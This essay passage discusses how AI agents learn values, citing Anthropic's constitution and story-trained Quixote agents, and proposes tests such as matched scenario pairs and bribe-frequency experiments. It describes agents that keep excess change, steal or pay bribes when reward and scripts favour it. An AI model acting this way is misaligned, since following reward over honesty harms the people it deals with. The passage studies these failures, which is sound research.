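Language models learn very differently from Quixote, but they offer an analogy. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), the AI company Anthropic replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why its Claude models should act in certain ways, and it uses the document in training. For example, Anthropic asks the models to put safety first when aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight at this stage of AI development, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This explanation can guide a model in new situations,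 which a plot graph can't do. Anthropic also kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Observing a model's behaviour is the only way to tell whether it acts on the reasons it has read.

### Tests that would tell them apart

Researchers haven't agreed on what the evidence should look like. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, observe that the turn to reinforcement learning has sidelined the philosophical literature that once guided machine ethics. They use metanormative theory, which studies the nature of norms and reasons, to clarify when such an agent's behaviour counts as moral. A behavioural test can show whether an agent's good conduct depends on a familiar script, though it probably can't show that the agent cares about anyone. Dependence on a script is the more urgent concern for people who have to deal with the agent.

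The clearest test of whether Quixote teaches values or typical behaviour is a new situation with the same moral stakes and no matching story. For example, the pharmacist could give the robot too much change. Testing this in Pharmacy World would take only one extra action, returning the money, but the result is predictable without running the test. The robot would keep the extra money, because returning it is off the script, loses a point and leads to no later reward.

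The outcome is less certain for agents that judge actions from descriptions. Superhero World, one of the text games that Al Nahian and colleagues built, comes close to testing this. The agent has to stop a bank robbery, which the comic never covered. It can beat an informant and shoot the robber, or do the informant a favour and persuade the robber to surrender, and the designers deliberately made the violent route shorter. Al Nahian and colleagues report that agents guided by the classifier performed more normative and altruistic actions than agents trained on the task alone, so some of what the classifier learned did transfer beyond the situations in the comic. But the classifier judges sentences that crowd workers wrote about each action, and it may be reacting to words like "beat" and "shoot", which sound bad in almost any story.

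Matched pairs of scenarios would test whether an agent follows values or typical behaviour. Each pair keeps the wording and the custom the same and changes only the fact that makes the act right or wrong. In both versions of one pair, "the robot takes the box from the counter and leaves", but in one of them the owner has already paid for the box by telephone. In another pair, the same five people stand between the robot and the counter, but in one version they have all been served and are sheltering from the rain. An agent that relies on wording or habit will treat both versions alike. Human judges could score the results if researchers ask them whether anyone was wronged. Judges in the text games were instead asked which agent showed more common sense, and they preferred a thief who stole gold.

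Another experiment would vary how many stories include a wrong act. The researchers could take 60 pharmacy stories and add a bribe for the clerk to four of them, then to 30, then to 55. An agent that had learned honesty should refuse to pay the bribe however common it became. Scheherazade's settings for the robbery graph suggest that four stories might be enough to change Quixote's behaviour. Four similar sentences can form a cluster, and if all four storytellers put the bribe before handing over the prescription, the confidence in that order is 14/16, or 0.875, above the threshold of 0.75. The bribe would then be a plot event, although 56 storytellers never mentioned it. With the reward from Robbery World, the robot could earn about as much for the bribe as for paying for the medicine.

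Finally, researchers could measure how far out of its way the agent will go to follow each custom. They would lengthen the honest route until the agent starts to steal, then run the same test on a custom that is harmless to break, such as going to the bank when the robot already has enough cash. An agent that valued honesty would give up the trip to the bank long before it stole anything. In the invented town, the Quixote agent gives up both at the same point, because it gets no reward for paying once it has skipped the bank.
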